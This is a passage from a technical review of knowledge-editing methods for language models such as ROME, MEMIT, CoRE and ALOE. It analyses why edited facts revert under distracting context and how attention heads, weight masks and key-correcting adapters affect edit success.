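| | MEMIT | 74.2% | 79.5% | 66.3% |

Without a prefix, the same edits made the new answer more probable than the old one at least 98% of the time.

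Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, and keeping only the cases in which a prefix had already brought the old answer back. These figures therefore don't measure how often edits revert in general. A ROME score of 55% means that ROME failed on about half of the cases, all of which were chosen because an edit had failed. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the cases, so its scores show that it often fails where at least one other editor failed.

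Every prefix also contains the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the prefix instead of recalling the old fact. Repeating "Asia", which is neither the old answer nor the new one, before "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" would help separate these explanations. If the model then answered "Asia", copying would be enough to explain the failure. Xie and colleagues didn't test such prefixes.

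Context can also override the new answer in edits that nobody had selected for failure. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested 120 CounterFact edits with two prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. The milder prompt states the new answer, says it can't be right, and asks for the correct one, without naming the old answer. After this prompt, ROME's edits held 36% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 3% in Llama-2-7B. After the stronger prompt, which also states the old fact, they held 7% and 41% of the time, respectively.

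These tests show that an edit can fail even when the old answer doesn't appear in the prompt. They are not fair tests of whether an edit worked, though, because a model that follows the prompt should arguably abandon the new answer here. Oddly, Llama-2 kept the new answer more often when the prompt also stated the old one, which simple copying can't explain. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still lists superficial editing as an open problem.

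### Where the old answer overtakes the new one

To find where the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the edit prompt with and without a prefix. They then copied one vector at a time from the run with the prefix into the run without it. If the answer changed, that vector carried enough of the prefix's influence to change it.

Copying the vector at the last subject token had an effect only in the earlier layers, where it lowered the new answer's probability, but not below the old answer's. Copying the vector at the final token of the prompt had an effect in the later layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one. Xie and colleagues call this the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

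The old answer had to become more likely than the new one at some layer, because the researchers had selected cases that reverted. Copying the final token's vector after the last layer always reproduces the prediction from the prefixed run. But the switch happened late, which suggests that much of the evidence for the old answer reaches the final token in the later layers.

Decoding the vectors gave similar results. At the last subject token, the prefix made the new answer less probable, especially in layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3-8B. ROME normally edits this model at layer 5, so the drop in probability starts at about the edited layer. We would expect this if the prefix changed the key and reduced the share of the edit delivered, but nobody measured that share on these prompts. In the earlier layers, the old answer still ranked below the new one at the subject, so the prefix weakened the edit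 there without restoring the old fact.

At the final token, the old answer was more probable in the output of some late attention layers than in their input, including layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3-8B edited with ROME. In MLPs, it was always less probable in the output than in the input. When the researchers set the output of these attention layers to zero during the prefixed run and repeated the copying test, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

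### Removing the heads that favour the old answer

Xie and colleagues then looked for the individual heads responsible by decoding each head's output at the final token and picking those that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. They set the outputs of these heads to zero. The table shows the average probabilities of the old and new answers on prefixed prompts.

| Model | Method | Old answer, before | Old answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
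|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| | MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| | MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| | MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

Removing these heads weakened the old answer much more than it strengthened the new one. The old answer still led on average in all six cases. With ROME in Llama, its lead shrank from 41 points to 15, but only about a fifth of the probability it lost went to the new answer, and the rest went to other words. These averages don't show how many individual prompts returned to the new answer.

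The heads seem to contribute to the reversal, but the test exaggerates how much they differ from other heads. The researchers chose them because they promoted the old answer, so removing them was almost certain to lower that answer's probability. A fairer test would compare this with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. However, self-repair may have hidden some of the chosen heads' effect.

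In a finer analysis, Xie and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into separate directions, then removed the 10% that contributed most to the old answer. In Llama edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%. The result narrows down where the old answer passes through the head but, as with the coarser analysis, doesn't show where the head got it.

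In Llama, all five heads analysed after MEMIT edits were also among the six analysed after ROME edits. Neither method changes attention weights, so these heads probably promoted the same kinds of answer before any edit. They could be extracting information about the subject that the unedited layers still supply, or copying the old answer from the prefix.

### One mask that undoes most edits

The rest of the model may still supply the old answer after an edit, yet the model gives the new one on ordinary prompts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that this happens because edits draw so much attention to the subject that the old fact can't reach the output. The evidence comes from a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights of the edited matrix and sets the others to zero.

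The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, applying it to the version of the matrix each edit produced. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one, with penalties for removing more than 10% of the weights and for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original model. They tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts with the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on one of the edited layers, using 1,000 edits made together, and tested it on 1,000 others.

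| Model | Method | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edits met this criterion. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2 for relations not used to train the masks, so the masks hadn't just learned the answers typical of ten relations.

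In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits. The success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT depend on a common set of weights that make later layers attend too much to the edited subject.

The results strongly support the claim that old facts survive an edit, but the claim about excess attention needs more evidence. In the paper's example, an edit changes Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. A mask trained on other facts can't contain the information that she discovered radium, so if applying the mask brings "radium" back, that information must still be somewhere in the model. This is unsurprising for a ROME edit, which changes only one layer.

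### What does the mask remove?

The mask doesn't return weights to their values before the edit. It sets them to zero, which removes original weights along with the changes ROME made to them. If $K$ is the mask and $\bar K$ marks the weights it removes, the masked matrix returns

$$(\hat W\odot K)\,k = \hat W k - (W\odot\bar K)\,k - (\Delta W\odot\bar K)\,k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Only the last term removes part of the edit. The term before it removes part of the original layer, and training can choose that part so that it counteracts the edit.

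In the paper's measurements, only 18% of the removed weights were ones that ROME had changed a lot. The size of the update at the masked positions was a tenth of its size over the whole matrix in GPT-2 XL, and about a seventh in Llama-3.2. Most of the update therefore survives the mask, and much of the reversal probably comes from removing original weights.

A comparison using a simpler method supports the same conclusion. The researchers reversed far more edits by setting the largest weights of the edited matrix to zero than by restoring their original values. They don't report this comparison for the trained mask, where it would be the clearest test because restoring the original values removes only the edit.

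Weakening the new answer's signal at the subject would be enough to satisfy the training objective, as long as other layers supply the old answer. Later heads would then have less of that signal to pass on, so they would contribute less to the new answer. Any successful reversal would produce this drop, though the paper reports it as evidence that the mask targets excess attention.

The blocking experiment doesn't prove that edits need the masked weights. An editor can set each output coordinate to any target value by changing only its unmasked weights, provided at least one of them multiplies a nonzero entry of the key. In GPT-2 XL, even the most heavily masked coordinate still had a quarter of its weights unmasked. ROME fails because its formula spreads the update over all the weights without accounting for the mask, though 38% of the edits still succeeded.

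In GPT-2 XL, the original model gave the old answers an average probability of 0.045, and the ROME-edited model gave the new ones 0.87. In Llama-3.2, the corresponding figures were about 0.00002 and 0.0002. That is an eightfold rise, but only to 0.02%. ROME's search normally aims for about 95%, so the researchers may have scored the wrong token, such as the answer without its leading space. If so, the reversal rates for Llama-3.2 compare two tokens that the model was never likely to output. The restored top predictions don't depend on which token was scored, and they still show that the mask undoes much of the edit's effect.

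### Does an edit need extra attention?

*One Mask to Rule Them All* measures "overattention" by how much attention layers contribute to the answer's logit, not by how much attention the subject receives. An edit can increase that contribution in two ways. Let $a$ be the attention weight a head gives to the subject, and $u$ the amount the subject's vector would add to the new answer's logit if it received all of that head's attention. After the edit, these become $a'$ and $u'$, and the contribution changes by

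$$a'u' - au = a\,(u'-u) + (a'-a)\,u'$$

The first term is the effect of reading a different vector with the same attention, and the second is the effect of attending to that vector more. A larger contribution could come entirely from the first term, which is the effect ROME is supposed to produce.

Attention weights change after editing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared them before and after ROME edits to GPT-J in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. Their prompts either asked about another attribute of the edited subject, or stated the edited fact and then asked about a neighbouring subject. The new answer is wrong in both cases. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also place the Louvre there.

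The wrong answer was more probable when the attention weights had changed more, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 for the two kinds of question. Wang and colleagues call this change attention drift. They then restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, leaving the edit in place. This reduced the new answer's probability by 54% on one kind of question and 90% on the other. Restoring only the attention paid to the last subject token had nearly as large an effect.

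This is good causal evidence that extra attention makes edits spill over into other questions. It doesn't show that edits need extra attention on their own prompts, because the researchers restored the weights only on prompts where the new answer was wrong. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing that, they repeated the search for the target value with a penalty on heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did in the original model.

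| Model | Search | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Same subject, other relation | Neighbouring subject, after the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.6% | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| | With penalty | 99.8% | 96.4% | 27.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.9% | 99.5% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| | With penalty | 99.8% | 96.9% | 47.7% | 58.5% |

The first two columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, and the last two show how often the correct answer was more probable than the new one. The penalty hardly lowered success on the edit prompts, which suggests that excess attention isn't the reason edits succeed. However, the scoring is lenient, and the penalty doesn't rule out smaller increases in attention.

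Wang and colleagues also made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with a search that treated the attention weights as fixed when computing each gradient, so it couldn't optimize for a change in attention. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. In the other half, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 71% of cases, compared with 98% for ordinary ROME. Ordinary ROME tended to change attention more on facts that were harder to edit with the restricted search (a correlation of 0.75).

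Extra attention seems to help with many edits, especially the difficult ones, but about half of them worked without a search designed to increase it. Those edits may still have used extra attention, because the attention weights could shift once the new value was in place. Restoring the original attention weights on the edit prompts themselves would show whether they did.

### What attribution shows about successful edits

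Cao and colleagues compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and putting the new fact in the prompt. They worked with GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. For each attention layer and MLP, they calculated how much adding its output $c$ to the residual stream $h$ at the final token changed the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$C(y) = \log p(y\mid h+c) - \log p(y\mid h)$$

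They then subtracted the same quantity measured in the unedited model. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the increase for the new answer, while attention and MLPs both lowered the old one. The MLPs added almost nothing to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a little in Llama-2.

The pattern was similar for all four methods, including the one that changes no weights, so promotion by attention is not specific to ROME and MEMIT. Once an edit has placed the new answer at the subject, ordinary recall would also produce this pattern, without the heads attending to the subject unusually strongly.

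The evidence that the old answer is suppressed is harder to interpret, because the answers compete for probability. Suppose the new answer has a probability of 0.3, and an attention layer raises its logit by 2 without affecting any other word. The old answer's log-probability still falls by

$$\ln\big(0.7 + 0.3\,e^{2}\big) \approx 1.07$$

which cuts its probability to about a third. By this measure, the layer has suppressed the old answer, although it did nothing to the old answer's logit. This may partly explain why Cao and colleagues found that MLPs help suppress the old fact, while *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which measured logits, found that later MLPs behaved much as they did before the edit.

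Their steering experiments are more informative because they intervene in the model. Cao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and shifted the outputs of chosen components towards those the model produces when it gives the new answer. Shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer on 98% of edit prompts, while shifting MLP outputs in the same layers did so on 3%. In layers 13 to 31 of Llama-2, the figures were 94% for attention and 0% for MLPs.

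With the attention shift, GPT-2 XL also kept the edited answer on 94% of the milder doubt prompts and 90% of the stronger ones, compared with 36% and 7% under ROME. Intervening on middle and late attention can therefore determine the answer, even when the prompt casts doubt on it. But this is a different kind of edit from ROME's, so the result doesn't show that attention in those layers determines whether ROME's edits succeed.

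### Can one mechanism explain these results?

One hypothesis fits most of this evidence. The new answer wins while the edit's signal at the final token is stronger than everything that favours the old answer. It loses when the context weakens that signal, strengthens the competing heads, or does both. As a rough formula, the new answer's lead is

$$A\,\rho\,g - B$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the edit delivered, and $A$ is the attention later heads give the subject, relative to what they give it on the edit prompt. The number $g$ is how far the full edit shifts the gap between the old and new answers on the edit prompt, and $B$ is the lead the rest of the model gives the old answer on the current prompt.

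In the earlier Slovenia example, $g$ is 6 and $B$ is 3, so "Antarctica" leads by 3 on the edit prompt. Suppose a prefix about Europe lowers both $A$ and $\rho$ to 0.8 and raises $B$ to 5. The edit then contributes only 3.84, and "Europe" wins by about 1.2. Either the weaker edit or the higher $B$ alone would have left "Antarctica" ahead, because 3.84 is more than the original $B$ of 3 and the full edit's 6 is more than 5.

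The hypothesis would explain why removing heads only partly undid the reversals that Xie and colleagues studied. Removing heads lowers $B$, but the edit at the subject stays weak. The hypothesis also fits the results on attention drift, because a larger $A$ favors the new answer on questions where it is wrong. The mask would work by reducing the signal that reaches the heads, so no special attention mechanism would be needed. Under this hypothesis, attention matters in the attribution results because it brings both sides of the sum to the final token.

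A change of context may also strengthen the old answer in more ways than the new one if edits are more localised than the model's original knowledge. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that they are, but this is a guess based on how well edits survive further training.

The formula is loose enough to fit almost any failure after the fact, so there is good reason not to treat it as established. It also treats attention and the share as simple multipliers, and it omits answers that are neither the old nor the new one, although these gained most of the probability when Xie and colleagues removed heads in Llama. None of the four studies measured $A$, $\rho$ and $B$ on the same prompts.

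A direct test would start with prompts that make an edited model revert to the old answer, then try to restore the new one. Xie and colleagues copied vectors from the prefixed run into the unprefixed one, which shows what can damage an edit. Copying the subject's vector in the other direction would show how much of the failure comes from a weakened edit. Restoring the attention weights from the unprefixed run, and separately removing the heads that promote the old answer, would test the other two terms. The hypothesis would be supported if each repair restored the new answer on some prompts and all three together restored it on nearly all of them. If the model still gave the old answer after all three, something else would have to be causing the failure.

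## Would better prompts or keys at edit time solve the problem?

If an edit fails on "Republic of Slovenia" because of its key, correcting the key should make the edit work, even with the same target value and the same later layers. Repairs are therefore useful tests of why edits fail, especially when they change only one thing, but many change more. RoSE changed both the covariance matrix and the wordings used in the search, editing at the relation token also meant editing a different layer, and circuit-based editing changed attention as well as the MLPs.

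### Correcting the key and leaving the value alone

Yan and colleagues come closest to changing only the key. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) places a small trained network, called an adapter, just before the edited matrix:

$$\hat k = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is a correction to the key, and $g(k)$ is a gate that switches the correction on or off for each token. Each fact had ten rewordings and ten shufflings of the subject's name. Half of them trained the adapter, and the other half were kept for testing. The training only moves keys and never uses the new answer.

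The table shows ROME's success rates without and with the adapter. The last column shows how many related facts the edit left intact.

| Model | Reworded, seen | Reworded, unseen | Shuffled, seen | Shuffled, unseen | Related facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.0 → 88.0% | 62.6 → 75.5% | 13.0 → 59.9% | 13.7 → 28.7% | 96.1 → 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.1 → 95.5% | 71.8 → 84.8% | 14.6 → 84.6% | 14.3 → 41.6% | 94.1 → 92.8% |
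| Qwen2-7B | 63.2 → 81.0% | 62.7 → 75.6% | 20.0 → 70.5% | 18.1 → 65.4% | 95.6 → 91.0% |

In Llama-2, success on reworded names rose by 27.0 points for names seen in training and 12.9 points for unseen ones. For shuffled names, the gains were 46.9 points for seen names and 15.0 points for unseen ones.

In Llama-2, the adapter removed 69% of the failures on seen names. This is good evidence that in most of those cases ROME had written a value the later layers could use, and the edit failed because the key was wrong. On ordinary paraphrases, which keep the subject's name, success rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%, as we would expect if the failures on paraphrases come from the value or the later layers.

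The adapter may do more than bring a key back to the edit key, however. Its main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{agg} = -\left|\frac{\hat k^{T}C^{-1}k_*}{\|\hat k\|}\right|$$

For a key of fixed length, this loss term is lowest when $\hat k$ points along $C^{-1}k_*$, not along $k_*$. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a key in that direction with the same length as the edit key would receive about five times the full edit. A second loss term keeps the edit key in place but doesn't stop other keys from overshooting. Using the absolute value is also a mistake, because a strongly negative similarity then lowers the loss as much as a positive one, and a negative share pushes the output away from the new answer. Yan and colleagues train each adapter for only ten steps, so its keys may not move far enough for these problems to matter.

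### What the gap between seen and unseen names implies

In Llama-2, the adapter learned a correction from five alternative names for Slovenia, but it removed only about a third of the failures on unseen reworded names. If the keys for all the names differed from the edit key in the same way, the correction would have worked for the other five too. Part of the correction is therefore shared across names, and the rest seems specific to each name.

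Success on unseen names may be limited because five names are too few to learn what they have in common, or because the model has no region of keys that contains the names for Slovenia and little else. Training the adapter on two, five and then fifty names would help distinguish these explanations. If success on unseen names kept rising with more names and the edit didn't affect other subjects, the problem would be a lack of examples.

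The results for Qwen2 suggest that the second reason matters too. Unseen names benefited almost as much as seen ones, but the edits did more damage. With EMMET, the adapter raised success on unseen reworded names from 70.5% to 89.2%, while the share of related facts kept fell from 92.5% to 76.4%. The paper's claim that REP lowers specificity by less than 1.6 points holds only for its Llama-2 results. A correction broad enough to apply to unseen names for a subject can also apply to other subjects, which is the tension behind Yan and colleagues' two bounds.

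The adapter also makes a scrambled "Slovenia" produce "Antarctica" more often. This helps establish the role of the key, but it is an undesirable effect for an edit to have.

### Using harder contexts in the search

Changing the prompts used to compute an edit is simpler than training an adapter. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) change MEMIT in two ways and call the resulting method CoRE.

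CoRE's first change is to replace MEMIT's usual prefixes, which have little to do with the fact, with 15 sentences: five built from the subject, five from the old answer and five from the new one. For the Slovenia edit, some would mention Europe. The new prefixes change both the key and the value.

The second change affects only the value. While searching for it, CoRE adds a penalty on how much the model's hidden states differ from one prefix to another:

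$$\mathcal{L}_{prefix} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

In this formula, $h_i^\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ with prefix $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, $D$ is the size of the state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search makes the same change under every prefix, so it can't control how far apart the states are at the edited layer. It can only find a change that leads to similar states in later layers. Park and colleagues had found that ordinary MEMIT edits make the states in later layers differ more between contexts than before the edit.

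They tested the method on CHED, their benchmark, which puts a sentence before each CounterFact prompt. Some sentences contain the old answer, and others contain a word related to it. If an edit makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, for example, the sentence might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and don't include the old one. The table shows results after 1,000 edits, first with the new prefixes alone and then with the penalty added.

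| | Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | New prefixes | Full CoRE | Mistral-7B, MEMIT | New prefixes | Full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preceding text | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Word related to the subject | 82.2% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| Word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| The old answer itself | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
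| Paraphrase | 73.2% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 77.1% |
| Neighbouring facts kept | 34.7% | 35.3% | 34.8% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 25.6% |

CoRE helps most when there is a distracting sentence, as expected if the old search never included one. In Llama-3, a word related to the old answer lowered MEMIT's success by 18.2 points and CoRE's by 9.3. The penalty alone raised success there from 80.1% to 83.1%. It doesn't change the key's formula or the prefixes, so at least some of the failures must have come from the value.

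Prefixes that contain the old answer are a harder case. They lowered success by 44.5 points with MEMIT and still lowered it by 37.0 with CoRE, even though five of CoRE's own prefixes are built from that answer. Training on such prefixes was clearly not enough, perhaps because the model can still copy the old answer from the prefix. The scoring also exaggerates the problem a little, because a model that answers "Antarctica" and then mentions Europe for some other reason counts as a failure.

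The paraphrase results are less informative than they look because many CounterFact paraphrases also start with an unrelated sentence. One record has a line about Mahatma Gandhi before a prompt about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was founded. CoRE's better scores on paraphrases may therefore come partly from handling the unrelated text rather than new wordings of the relation.

On zsRE paraphrases, which have no distracting sentence in front of them, CoRE gained 1.4 points in Llama-3, gained nothing in Mistral and lost 0.7 points in GPT-J. So harder prefixes mostly protect against the kind of context they resemble. In GPT-J, PMET did about as well as CoRE on CHED without any of these changes (76.6% against 76.7% when the context included a word related to the old answer).

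Park and colleagues also moved the distracting sentence into a user's message. When the sentence contained a word related to the old answer, MEMIT's success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.9%, and CoRE's from 93.8% to 84.9%. (These rates are higher than in the table because the researchers counted only the first ten tokens.) With random text instead, MEMIT's rate was 87.4%, so most of its drop came from what the sentence was about. The researchers' measurements hardly support their suggestion that CoRE works by making the model pay less attention to words related to the old answer. Such a word received the most attention of any word before the prompt in 57.8% of cases after CoRE, 59.1% after MEMIT, and 61.8% in the unedited model.

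Varying the context has a much larger effect in diffusion models, where text after the prompt can also change the subject's key. Guo and colleagues computed edits with no added text, with text before the prompt, and with text on both sides.

| Text added when computing the edit | LLaDA-8B, paraphrases | LLaDA-8B, neighbouring facts | Dream-7B, paraphrases | Dream-7B, neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
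| None | 38.2% | 76.1% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Before | 49.4% | 75.1% | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Before and after | 67.9% | 73.7% | 99.2% | 73.0% |

Adding text on both sides raised paraphrase success by about 30 points in each model and lowered the score on neighbouring facts by about three points. An editor of an ordinary language model has no equivalent way to make the key more robust. Better contexts at edit time can therefore solve much more of the problem in one architecture than in another.

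### Learning when an edit should fire

A ROME edit can reach a prompt at any strength. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, replace this with a learned threshold. They keep the original matrix and add a gated output for each edit $i$:

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i u_i\,\phi\!\left(\alpha_i\Big(\frac{v_i^{T}h}{\|h\|}-\tau_i\Big)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the key, the vector entering the matrix. The vector $v_i$ is the edit's address, which determines which keys activate it, and $u_i$ is what the edit writes. The function $\phi$ is close to 0 when the match between $h$ and $v_i$ is well below the threshold $\tau_i$, and close to 1 when it is well above. $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply $\phi$ switches between the two.

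With a threshold, "Republic of Slovenia" could receive 90% of an edit while Croatia receives none, even if their similarities to the address are 0.5 and 0.4. ROME would deliver nearly equal shares to both. The threshold only works if rewordings of a question are more similar to the address than all other prompts are, so ALOE has to learn addresses that meet this condition. It trains them on paraphrases, unrelated prompts, and questions about the same subject with a different relation.

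Li and colleagues first tested these addresses separately from the values. They used 632 CounterFact edits with subjects and wordings that were new to the addressing system, and compared each query with 16 other relations for the same subject. With learned addresses, 99.1% of the queries that should match passed the threshold, compared with 18.0% when using the model's raw activations. The learned addresses also let through only 4.2% of the queries that shouldn't match. This suggests that the activations contain enough information to recognise a reworded question, but that measuring simple similarity between raw activations isn't enough to extract it.

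The finished editor, ALOE, did far worse. After 839 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the gate for the right edit averaged 0.860 on the original requests and 0.057 on rephrasings. Across three models and three benchmarks, ALOE gave the new answer on only 21.7 to 47.2% of rephrasings, though it left 98.1 to 100% of unrelated outputs unchanged.

The problem arose between the address test and the finished model. After learning the addresses, ALOE adjusts them and sets their thresholds using hidden states from text that the model generates after each original request. Those states may lie well inside a region that rephrasings don't reach, which would explain why the gates stayed closed. The reported ablations can't confirm this. Leaving out the threshold-setting step lowered locality by 96.5 points and improved generalisation only slightly, perhaps because hundreds of edits then fired at once and interfered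 with each other.

The gate values don't account for all of the results either. If an open gate has a value of about 0.86, an average of 0.057 means that roughly 7% of rephrasings opened it. Yet ALOE succeeded on at least three times as many. Some edits may work with a barely open gate, or the gates may open at tokens the measurement didn't cover. The average gate value doesn't prove that missed paraphrases are address failures, though that conclusion is plausible.

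An editor can sometimes generalise well without changing other facts. On zsRE in Llama-2, AlphaEdit succeeded on 89.1% of rephrasings and ALOE on 46.4%, and neither changed any of the unrelated outputs. On CounterFact in Llama-3.1, AlphaEdit succeeded on 81.3% of rephrasings but left only 32.5% of unrelated outputs unchanged. The size of the trade-off between generalising and preserving other facts depends on the model and on how close the benchmark's "unrelated" prompts are to the edit.

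### Do the edit prompts determine what happens elsewhere?

Each of these repairs adds examples of what the edit should cover and works best on prompts like those examples. Ye and colleagues argue that the difficulty is general, because many different models fit the same edit data equally well.

Formally, let $p$ be the distribution described by the text of the edit, and $P_{\theta'}$ the edited model's distribution. The edit fits its data perfectly when

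$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p\,\|\,P_{\theta'}\,\big] = 0$$

If a prompt $z$ doesn't occur in the edit text, then $p(z)=0$ and the divergence doesn't depend on how the model continues $z$. Two models can both complete "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Antarctica" and have exactly the same loss, but give different answers about the Republic of Slovenia. Ye and colleagues conclude that fitting the edit provides "no direct guarantee" for other prompts. The model's behavior on those prompts depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning everything besides the data that leads it to one solution over another, such as the choice of layer.

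The proof is correct, but it only rules out a guarantee based on the edit loss alone. Some models that fit the edit also generalise perfectly, and the proof doesn't establish how likely a method is to find one. The same argument applies to almost everything a language model does. Pre-training data doesn't contain most of the prompts that people type, yet models often answer them well.

Ye and colleagues direct the argument mainly at multi-hop questions, but a paraphrase that isn't in the edit text also has $p(z)=0$. In their own results, ROME and MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one on 95 to 99% of such paraphrases in Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5. That criterion is lenient, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour outside the edit data is unpredictable.

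The argument also applies to models whose answers to different prompts can vary freely, but in ROME they can't. Once an editor has chosen the layer, the key, the target value and $C$, the formula has exactly one solution, which determines how much of the edit every other key receives. The choice among solutions is made earlier, mostly during the search for the target value, and the learning-rate experiment showed how much it can matter.

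It matters which biases lead to good solutions, but the argument does little to identify them. Ye and colleagues point out that MEMIT's bias is ambiguous, since changing the vector at "Slovenia" could mean "change its continent" or "say Antarctica whenever Slovenia comes up". Adding prompts settles such ambiguities one at a time. Including a question about Slovenia's currency in the loss would count against the second reading, but it would not further constrain the model's answer for "the Slovenian state".

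They would rather rely on the model's ability to combine facts, as the edited models often did when they answered multi-hop questions in a chat. Those results give some support to the idea that more capable models combine facts better. With ROME, the average score for agreement with the new fact rose from 49.6 out of 100 in the small Qwen1.5-0.5B to 65.8 in Qwen3.5, with Llama-3.1 and Mistral in between, which roughly matches the order of the models' general ability. However, four models from three families are weak evidence of a trend, and the improvement is modest given how much more capable Qwen3.5 is than Qwen1.5-0.5B.

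This route depends on inductive bias too. It works only if the edit leaves the other facts and the model's reasoning intact, and by Ye and colleagues' own argument, fitting the edit data doesn't guarantee that. The model also can't reason from the new fact if the question calls the subject by a name that doesn't trigger the edit, unless it first writes out the name that does.
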